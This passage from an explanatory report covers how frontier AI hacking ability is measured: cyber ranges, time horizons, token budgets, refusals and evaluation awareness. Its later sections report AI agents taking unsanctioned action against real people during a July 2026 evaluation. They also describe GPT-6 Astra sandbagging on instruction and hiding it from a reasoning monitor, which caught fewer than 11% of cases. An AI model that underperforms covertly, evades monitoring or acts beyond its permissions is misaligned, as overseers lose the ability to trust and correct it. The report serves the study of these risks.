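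Doing Life also suggests that ordinary precautions still help. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts in the spring, but Mythos 5, a later model, succeeded in only two of ten on a network with basic protections. The ranges differ in other ways, so the protections may not explain the whole gap. As in AISI's other ranges, no human defenders took part, and Martin quotes AISI's warning that neither range "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network".

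### Open ranges, private scenarios and real devices

AISI describes its ranges but does not let others run them, so outside researchers cannot repeat its measurements. For *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published both the tasks and the software for running and checking them.

AgentCyberRange has two parts. One contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, which a model attacks from outside. The other has eight simulated company networks, with 156 machines in total, where the model starts with a foothold and tries to extend it. The networks include machines with no useful weakness, so the model can't assume everything it finds matters.

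GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, did best of the six AI systems that Liu and colleagues tested, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. To learn why models failed, the researchers repeated the tests with progressively more information about the targets. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's scores rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. Knowing where to look was clearly part of the difficulty, but the model still failed more than half of each set of tasks.

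Some of the networks also contain active or deceptive defences, including honeypots, which are decoys that alert defenders when an intruder touches them. The AI systems sometimes got past the defences on individual machines, but they also triggered honeypots and left warning signs. These results are valuable because AISI's ranges provide little evidence about whether AI systems can avoid detection. A model that sets off several alarms might still succeed in Zero Energy but fail against a company with an attentive security team.

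The systems also found real vulnerabilities that were not on the benchmark's list, including previously unknown ones in popular software. A test built around a fixed list of flaws can miss these finds and understate what a model can do. Because the tasks are public, they may also end up in training data, so a high score in 2027 would be harder to trust than the scores Liu and colleagues reported.

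Irregular keeps its scenarios private. It bases them on research into real, high-impact attacks and designs each to measure individual skills within a complete operation, so a developer can see which skill limited the model and direct its safeguards accordingly. When Irregular announced the suite, no model it had tested could solve any of the scenarios. The announcement describes Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, an attack campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, as recent.

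By September 2026, Irregular was reporting results on CyScenarioBench, a suite of long attack scenarios. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%. If CyScenarioBench uses the scenarios that Irregular announced earlier, those scenarios went from completely unsolved to mostly solved in less than a year.

FrontierCyber is the most realistic evaluation, with targets that include real phones, routers and databases with their normal defences in place. Irregular's paper *FrontierCyber* presents it as a compromise between testing models on known flaws and having them search for unknown flaws in the wild. Tests on known flaws are repeatable but prone to contamination. Searches for unknown flaws avoid contamination, but their results depend on which product the testers chose, how they set up the model and how lucky they were. FrontierCyber specifies the system, the goal and the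 starting position, but lets the model choose how to reach the goal.

As with Zero Energy, no one knows beforehand how hard such a challenge is, so Irregular estimates the difficulty from features such as how closely other researchers have examined the software and how strong its protections are. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, then compares these ratings with the models' results.

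The early results suggest that these estimates are rough. According to Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, so its success rate didn't fall as the rated difficulty rose. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, so it also did better on Hard than on Medium. Small numbers of challenges could produce such reversals by chance, and challenges that are hard for people may be easy for a model. Developers should be careful about treating the Hard label as a measure of danger. The comparison between the models doesn't depend on the labels, and GPT-6 Astra did much better in every group except Elite, where both failed.

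Irregular also looks for partial progress. For example, its testers can install an app with a unique name on a phone and give the model access only through the browser, which should not be able to see the phone's other apps. If the name then appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably obtained information from outside the browser. Unlike Zero Energy, this kind of test could give a developer some warning before models start to succeed completely.

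FrontierCyber uses live products, so the test changes over time. If a model finds an unknown flaw, Irregular reports it to the manufacturer, and once the flaw is public, the challenge no longer measures discovery. Software updates can also close a route of attack or open a new one. Irregular uses dated snapshots to record the exact challenges, software versions and scoring rules. It warns that a result from June is not comparable with one from September, even on the same snapshot, because flaws may have become public in between. The test can stay current, but testers who want to measure a trend have to run the old and new models again at the same time.

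### Months to build, and how long to beat?

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and Irregular announced FrontierCyber six months after starting work on it. Models kept improving in the meantime. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so it must have started on Zero Energy by mid-June, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Zero Energy's designers had to guess what models two generations ahead could do, and they underestimated them.

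Building the Zero Energy range faster would have helped only a little. It took five months of expert work to build, and if it had been ready in July, it would have stayed unsolved for about two months. Among the models with published results, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 would have failed it, and GPT-6 Astra would have solved it by September.

Realism makes a test harder, but it does not slow the models' progress. The Last Ones lasted longer than Zero Energy mainly because the first models to attempt it were much weaker. GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps of The Last Ones, while GPT-6 Astra was among the first models tested on Zero Energy.

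Zero Energy can still identify weaker models, such as Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a saturated puzzle suite can. Developers who want early warning, though, benefit most from the period when models make partial progress without finishing. The Last Ones had such a period, but AISI's published results for Zero Energy show none.

Testers can get more use out of a range if they design it so that they can change it later. AISI made a harder version of Doing Life, and plans to give the next version of Zero Energy two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. This would correct the ambiguity that the misconfiguration caused, and a model that succeeded only from the foothold would show partial progress. AISI also said in the spring that it was adding active defences to its ranges, which would make them harder without requiring a new network each time.

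## How is progress measured once the hardest tasks are solved?

Once a model solves every task in an evaluation, its developer needs another way to tell whether the next model is better. Many testers use the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR introduced the method for software work in March 2025, and AISI and others have applied it to hacking. A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but testers can only measure one while they have long tasks that the model fails, and by spring 2026 they were running out of such tasks.

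### From expert hours to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR determines the length of its tasks. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single slow attempt counts for less. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

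The model then attempts each task six times, and METR records how often it succeeds. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and they check that the token budget was large enough. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to this decline, with the same shape as the exam-question formula but with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. One way to write it is:

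P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes an expert time *t*, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* / 4^(1/β). If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on two-hour tasks 50% of the time, 30-minute tasks 80% of the time and eight-hour tasks 20% of the time. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so one study's 80% horizon is not comparable with another's 50% horizon.

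A horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works on it. The South Korean news site Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved one of AISI's reverse-engineering tasks in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while AISI estimated that an expert might need about 12 hours.

A model with a two-hour 50% horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

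The human times also come from people who, like a freelancer, are new to the project. Someone who already knew the system would be faster, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of that person's work.

METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. Epoch AI points out that the search for vulnerabilities can often run in parallel too, so a model with a modest time horizon could still find many flaws if someone paid to run enough copies of it.

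### How fast the horizon grows

To measure progress, testers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. The doubling time *D* is the number of months the horizon takes to double. A horizon of *h*₀ today becomes *h*₀ × 2^(*m*/*D*) after *m* months.

AISI calculates its time horizons at 80% reliability from its short hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Human experts have timed just over a third of these tasks, and AISI uses expert estimates for the others. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

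The difference between 8 and 4.7 months adds up quickly. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Starting from there, the horizon a year later would be:

- 16 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 45 minutes at the November rate
- 16 × 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 94 minutes at the February rate

After two years, the slower rate gives a task length of about two hours and the faster rate about nine. Even at the faster rate, reaching eight hours would have taken almost two years, but Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's eight-hour tasks less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out.

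AISI also checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check can't detect an error that affects every model, such as a wrong figure for how long a human takes to complete a long task.

Independent estimates for hacking are similar. In mid-2025, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months.

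Lyptus then ran a larger study with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* lists seven benchmarks in the study, including Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. It grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, or one doubling at the recent rate, so the best open-weight model would have had about half the horizon of the best closed models.

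METR's software horizons have grown at a similar or faster pace. The METR figures below come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except for the last row, which AISI calculated from METR's results.

| Measured by | Type of task | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | Up to November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
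| Peters | Hacking | 50% | About five years to mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR | Software | 50% | Since 2019 | 6.5 months (196 days) |
| METR | Software | 50% | Since 2023 | 4.3 months (131 days) |
| METR | Software | 50% | Since 2024 | 2.9 months (89 days) |
| AISI, from METR's results | Software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

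In both the Lyptus and METR results, the doubling time is shorter for recent years than for the whole period. The studies are not fully independent, because METR's suite also includes hacking tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the suite had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from capture-the-flag contests. A developer who trained a model on such contests could raise its "software" horizon without making it much better at writing software.

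### Why the growth rate is more reliable than the horizon

The studies agree much more closely on how fast horizons grow than on how long they are. Peters put the best models of mid-2025 at six minutes. Working backwards from Lyptus's three hours, with horizons doubling every 5.7 months, gives a little over an hour for the same date, roughly twelve times as long. The two studies used different tasks and setups. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists single-shot evaluations among the earlier study's clear limitations.

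Two studies can produce different horizons but the same trend. If every human completion time in a study is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long, but the horizon still takes the same time to double. An error changes the trend only if it affects short and long tasks differently.

METR treats the times people take to complete tasks as exact and ignores the people who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that adding the uncertainty in those times, or counting the failures, changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the failures had a much larger effect on the horizons themselves, raising them by 28–47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful times alone indicate. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move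 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, which could distort the trend itself.

The usual fit also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for models, which may not hold. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

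The easy stretch could make recent progress look faster than it was. METR estimates that GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes, so the best models crossed the easy stretch between those two releases, and doubling times since 2023 include it. It wouldn't inflate progress beyond 30 minutes, and AISI's hacking tasks may not have an easy stretch. Developers would be safer if they also looked at the success rates behind the curve, and Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with every horizon.

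Measured time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and corrected or removed some old ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mostly because the new suite made old models look weaker and new ones stronger.

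### Where the curve runs out of failures

The fitted curve can show where a model's success begins to fall only if the model fails some of the long tasks. If it solves all the longest tasks, the curve could start to fall just beyond them or far beyond them, and the data would fit either case.

AISI reached this point when it tested Mythos Preview. AISI's longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt with the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

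Mythos Preview still failed almost a third of the time on AISI's expert tier, so task length was apparently no longer the main thing that made a task hard for it. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. The more often this happens, the less accurately a time horizon predicts which tasks a model will fail.

METR has also had trouble measuring the most capable models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports that the organization estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower end, a gap equal to about a year of progress at recent doubling times. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its task suite could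 not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### What six out of six can show

A model that solves six out of six hacking tasks may still fail many others of the same length. Suppose the six are drawn independently from all hacking tasks of that length, and the model fails a share *f* of all such tasks. Its chance of solving all six is then (1 − *f*)⁶. If *f* were 39%, the model would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time, so six successes can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 39% at the usual 95% confidence level.

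For *n* tasks without a failure, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

| Tasks solved without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The six long tasks are too few to establish on their own that Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of eight hours, because that would take at least 14 tasks without a failure. AISI's fitted curve also uses the shorter tasks, which adds evidence, but the estimate then depends on the assumption that success falls smoothly with task length.

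Running the same six tasks more often would not solve the problem. Ten attempts at each would give 60 successes, which would be good evidence that the model can reliably solve these six tasks but little evidence that it can solve a seventh. For about two thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, all six attempts ended the same way, so the repeats added almost nothing. Similarly, the Astra models' 23 successes on Zero Energy all come from one network, so they are little evidence of how the models would perform on others.

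Higher reliability is even harder to measure. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, which agrees with the last row of the table. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty for the measurement to work. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. This is a problem for defenders, because a company that lets a model patch its systems unsupervised may well need 99% reliability.

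### Making the test harder by limiting the model

AISI kept its horizon measurable by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and using a simple scaffold. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. A fixed limit also makes results comparable between old and new models, since each gets the same budget.

Because each attempt is limited to 2.5 million tokens, the horizon understates what the models can do. AISI allows up to 40 times as many, 100 million, on its cyber ranges and expects performance would probably keep improving beyond that. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon more than tripled when its budget rose from two to ten million tokens.

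The limit probably also makes progress look slower than it is. AISI found that recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so a fixed limit lowers their results more than those of older models. A horizon measured this way is useful for ranking models on equal terms, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe, because an attacker can use a larger budget.

The limit did not solve the problem for long either, as Mythos Preview's six perfect results show. Researchers have run into the same problem outside hacking with a different restriction, which forbids the model to write out any reasoning before it answers. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The S-shaped curve no longer fit the data well, so the paper gives only a rough range for the 50% horizon, from 8 minutes to an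 hour.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, published in June 2026, doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind the more general Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assigns each model a single ability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores together.

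The index can compare models that took different tests. If one model took Cybench and CyberGym and another took CyberGym and ExploitBench, their CyberGym scores connect the other two tests to the same scale. The index can also include benchmarks that count success differently. OpenAI's puzzle suite counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, while most of the others use the average of single attempts, so the index can treat the OpenAI suite as an easier test.

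Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score on each benchmark. It estimated that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so it treated 95% as the maximum. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the full control the test requires, so it treated 65% as the maximum there.

GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym would then amount to about 61–71% of the solvable tasks, so the benchmark is probably closer to saturation than the raw score suggests. The calculation is approximate because OpenAI used a slightly smaller version of the test and removed the time limit.

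On the Cyber-ECI, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months), and an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5. The intervals for the April version and GPT-5.5 overlap slightly, but both include the same uncertainty about the trend line, so the overlap is weak evidence that the two models were equally capable.

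AISI's horizons had also placed both models above the trend, but could not measure the gap between them. The index could measure it, mainly because it included newer tests that neither model had saturated. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench, which is Anthropic's test of exploits against financial programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

An index can therefore combine the information in its tests, but it can't measure ability beyond the hardest one. GPT-6 Astra saturated ExploitBench less than three months after Epoch AI published the Cyber-ECI, so the index would depend more on ExploitGym and the ranges to distinguish between models at that level. The Cyber-ECI also mostly measures skill at building exploits. Only one of its benchmarks is explicitly about defence, and Epoch AI found no public unsaturated test of whether a model can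 find flaws in source code.

### Longer tasks and falling costs

Longer tasks would make the time horizon measurable again, but timing humans on them takes many hours of expert work. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more. Because the time horizon grows exponentially, doubling the length of the longest task keeps a suite useful for only one more doubling time. If AISI extended its longest task from 12 to 96 hours, its suite would stay useful for about 14 more months at the February rate. An expert would need twelve eight-hour days to complete one 96-hour task, and several experts would have to try it before AISI had a reasonable estimate.

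METR has nevertheless taken this approach. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

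In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. If models could do this well, testers could build hard tasks as quickly as models learn to solve them, which would ease the shortage of tests. Designing evaluations is the slowest part of the work, and for now it still depends on human experts.

Testers can also measure the expected cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. This cost can keep falling after the success rate has reached 100%, as it did on Zero Energy. A model that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time costs $80 per success, while one that costs $30 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs about $33. Irregular found that successful runs on FrontierCyber were substantially cheaper with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming both models had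 the same price per token.

Falling costs matter because they let more attackers afford an operation and let each attacker try more targets. But costs depend partly on what companies charge, and a model solving the same task for less money doesn't show whether it can now solve a harder one.

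## How much ability does a standard test setup leave hidden?

Recent models can make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Testers usually cap each attempt in tokens, turns, time or money, and assume that a larger allowance would barely change the result. That was mostly true until late 2025, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly made failed attempts longer. AISI and Irregular tested the assumption on newer models and found that it no longer held.

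### What a larger budget reveals

AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private task suites on models released before November 2025 and on models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps in the exchange between the model and its tools). Because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, AISI added a tool that compacts the earlier history, and Irregular did something similar.

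Older and newer models both did better with a larger token budget, but the newer ones gained more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If *S*₀ is the success rate at a budget *B*₀, the rate at a larger budget *B* is:

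S(*B*) = *S*₀ + *k* × log₂(*B* / *B*₀)

Here *k* is the gain per doubling. To illustrate, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. These are not measured results, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so *k* is about 5.4 points, and the same line gives:

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate |
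|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 17% |
| 50 million | 30% |
| 100 million | 35% |
| About 660 million | 50% |

Success rates can't keep rising with the token budget indefinitely, because they can't pass 100%, and a model may stop improving long before that. Until then, the tester has to double the budget each time to gain the same few percentage points. An attacker faces the same prices but needs no extra skill to spend more. In AISI's study of its first two cyber ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

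Single runs are still cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid an average of about $10 per run, and always less than $60. Irregular's averages rose from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for most hard ones and nearly $100 for a few. At $10 a run, ten attempts at each of 95 tasks would cost about $9,500 per model. A large developer can afford that, but a university group that wants to test every new model may not be able to.

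AISI says the experiment's samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to give precise success rates. It also can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model, although models with the same type of scaffold gained different amounts. The pattern may not extend far beyond hacking, since METR's results suggest it does not hold for all software engineering tasks.

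In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with a larger budget, according to The Decoder, but part of the gain may have come from retrying tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short summary of the study, says that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. If so, the model got a second try at those tasks, which helps even when the budget stays the same.

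The horizon formula gives a rough estimate of how much a second try could add. If each try has about a 29% chance of success, two independent tries have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. With β = 1, a model has a 29% chance on tasks about 2.4 times as long as its 50% horizon. A second try alone could therefore raise a horizon of 3.1 hours to about 7.5 hours. This estimate is generous, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason. Still, it would be a mistake to credit the whole increase to the extra tokens.

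### What a success costs

Irregular has proposed cost per success, which includes the cost of the failed attempts, as a way to judge whether an attack would be economical. The result depends on where the tester sets the limit. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard task under each of three limits:

| Limit per attempt | Average cost of an attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
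| 5 million tokens | $1.00 | 1 | $100 |
| 20 million tokens | $3.50 | 10 | $35 |
| 50 million tokens | $8.00 | 16 | $50 |

AISI and Irregular both found that, on their difficult tasks, the cost per success was lowest with an intermediate limit on each attempt. A tight limit ends almost every attempt before the model can finish, so the rare success is expensive. With a loose limit, much of the money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong because the model made a fatal mistake or chose an approach that can't work.

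AISI suggests using the dip to choose a budget, so that testers learn as much as possible for the money. This works for estimating what a typical attack would cost, but less well for ruling out a danger, because the dip marks the budget with the lowest cost per success, not the most the model can do. In the example, raising the limit from 20 million to 50 million tokens costs another $450 and brings six more successes, at $75 each. An attacker with a valuable target would pay that, so finding out what such an attacker could achieve requires testing beyond the dip.

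OpenAI reports that, across Irregular's three suites, a success cost about a third as much with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price per token.

### A weak scaffold

A large budget does little for a model that can't keep track of its work, so budget and scaffold have to improve together. Two weeks of work on the scaffold alone raised AISI's results by nearly ten percentage points.

A poor scaffold probably lowers performance most on long tasks. A better one might fix some of the weaknesses that Irregular saw in models in late 2025, for example by keeping a clearer record of what the model has already tried. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, which had the same trouble with multi-stage operations, notes that finding the model's upper limit might require other scaffolds.

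OpenAI's expert-led tests of GPT-6 Astra used a much more generous setup than most benchmarks. The model could use the web and up to 64 subagents (AI agents that work on parts of the job). Experts supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. It took 29 hours to produce a working exploit for a widely used browser, so a test with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the normal protections, and adapting the exploit to the official release took another 12 hours.

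OpenAI did not publish the same test with a simpler setup, so the result doesn't show how much the subagents added. Because the test banned human help, it may also understate what people could do with the model. In most AI-assisted vulnerability research, an expert suggests where to look and steers the model away from dead ends.

Faulty grading can hide ability too. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in JavaScript engines, could not accurately trace the flaws a model reported to their causes in the code. This capped scores however capable the model was. OpenAI added a second AI agent to check the cause and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

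### Refusals during testing

The clearest public figures on refusals come from biology. OpenAI uses an expert score of 80% as a guide for a test of practical laboratory knowledge, which has 60 multiple-choice questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct.

Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 questions that the model declined to answer in full. Counting all 16 as correct gives the highest score the model could have earned without refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, instead leaves refused questions out of its scores. Here that would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. This method assumes that the model would do equally well on the questions it refuses, which may be wrong if those questions are harder than the rest.

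Neither correction works well for a long hacking task. If a model refuses at the third of 32 steps, testers don't learn whether it could have completed the other 29. They therefore try to remove the cause of refusals before the test starts, by switching off the filters around the model, using a version without the training that makes it refuse, or both. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute disables some safety filters and allows access to the open internet to find out whether a model could be misused for cyberattacks.

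Such tests also carry risks. The report describes a routine evaluation in July 2026 during which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Developers train the version that doesn't refuse separately, so it can be more or less capable than the released model. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the standard GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and a version that doesn't refuse scored 0.35. On another biological prediction test, the standard model scored 0.42 and the other version scored 0.45. These gaps are small and may be due to chance, but OpenAI runs both versions and reports the higher score, which makes sense when the aim is to find the most a model can do.

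### An early checkpoint

Outside testers often evaluate a model while its developer is still training it, so their results apply to a checkpoint that may be weaker than the model people eventually use.

Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, only when AISI tested a newer checkpoint. Anyone who applied the first report to that later version would have believed that the model could not finish the attack. AISI points out that a notable jump in ability doesn't always require a new model release, because later versions of the same model can also change AISI's estimates.

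Early testing is also often rushed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. METR, by contrast, received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Version changes also make it harder to compare one system card with the next. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so they may differ from the figures it published at the time. It also changed its scoring and test infrastructure for ExploitBench between the GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra system cards, which raised scores slightly. A reader who compares scores from the two cards may credit the newer model with an improvement that came from the test changes.

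### When a model recognises the test

More money, better engineering or a newer checkpoint can fix the problems above. The model's own behavior can also raise or lower a score, and that is harder to correct for.

OpenAI looked for evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning. In a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, the model showed signs of thinking it was being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was much higher in Apollo's staged scenarios, at 41.1% with one high reasoning setting and 50.6% with the maximum. GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7% at the first of those settings. Tasks based on real work are presumably harder to recognise as tests than scenarios written to tempt the model.

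These percentages cover only what a model writes down. Apollo warned, in a quote reported by the news site Forkast, that an earlier fall in the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that the model was less aware of being tested, or that its awareness was "less visible to evaluators". So a low rate is not very reassuring, although a high one does show that the problem exists.

A model's awareness that it is being tested could lower its cyber score. On a set of especially hard ExploitGym tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning often turned to whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model that decides a task is impossible may give up on one it could have solved. Awareness could also raise a score if a model takes risks in a simulated network that it would avoid in a real one.

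There is little public evidence on how large either effect is. OpenAI did check whether awareness explained why GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious misconduct flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding simulation. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had voiced awareness, Astra had 57% fewer, so voiced awareness did not explain the difference. Cyber testers could compare success rates in the same way, but they would miss any awareness that did not appear in the model's reasoning.

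### Deliberate underperformance

To find out whether it would notice sandbagging, OpenAI told its models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then told the models to hide the sandbagging, and had another AI model check their reasoning for signs of it. This monitor caught nearly all the cases from GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% of those from GPT-6 Astra.

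OpenAI also tried the first layer of the monitoring system it uses in practice, which sees the model's actions as well as its reasoning. On the same multiple-choice test, this layer caught almost nothing from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch GPT-6 Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

The experiment shows that GPT-6 Astra can hide poor effort when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. When OpenAI only mentioned that someone was monitoring the reasoning, the model did not hide its underperformance on this test. Even so, a clean transcript is much weaker evidence of honest effort for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models, where developers could argue that deliberate failure would show up in the reasoning.

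Sandbagging matters only where a model fails. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so sandbagging can't have lowered its result there. It also failed all seven of Irregular's Elite challenges, and sandbagging could in principle explain that. Those challenges were more likely too hard, since the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the suite and Irregular had rated these seven the most difficult. But a developer would cite the failures as evidence that the model has limits, so they deserve the closest check.

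### Success by an unintended route

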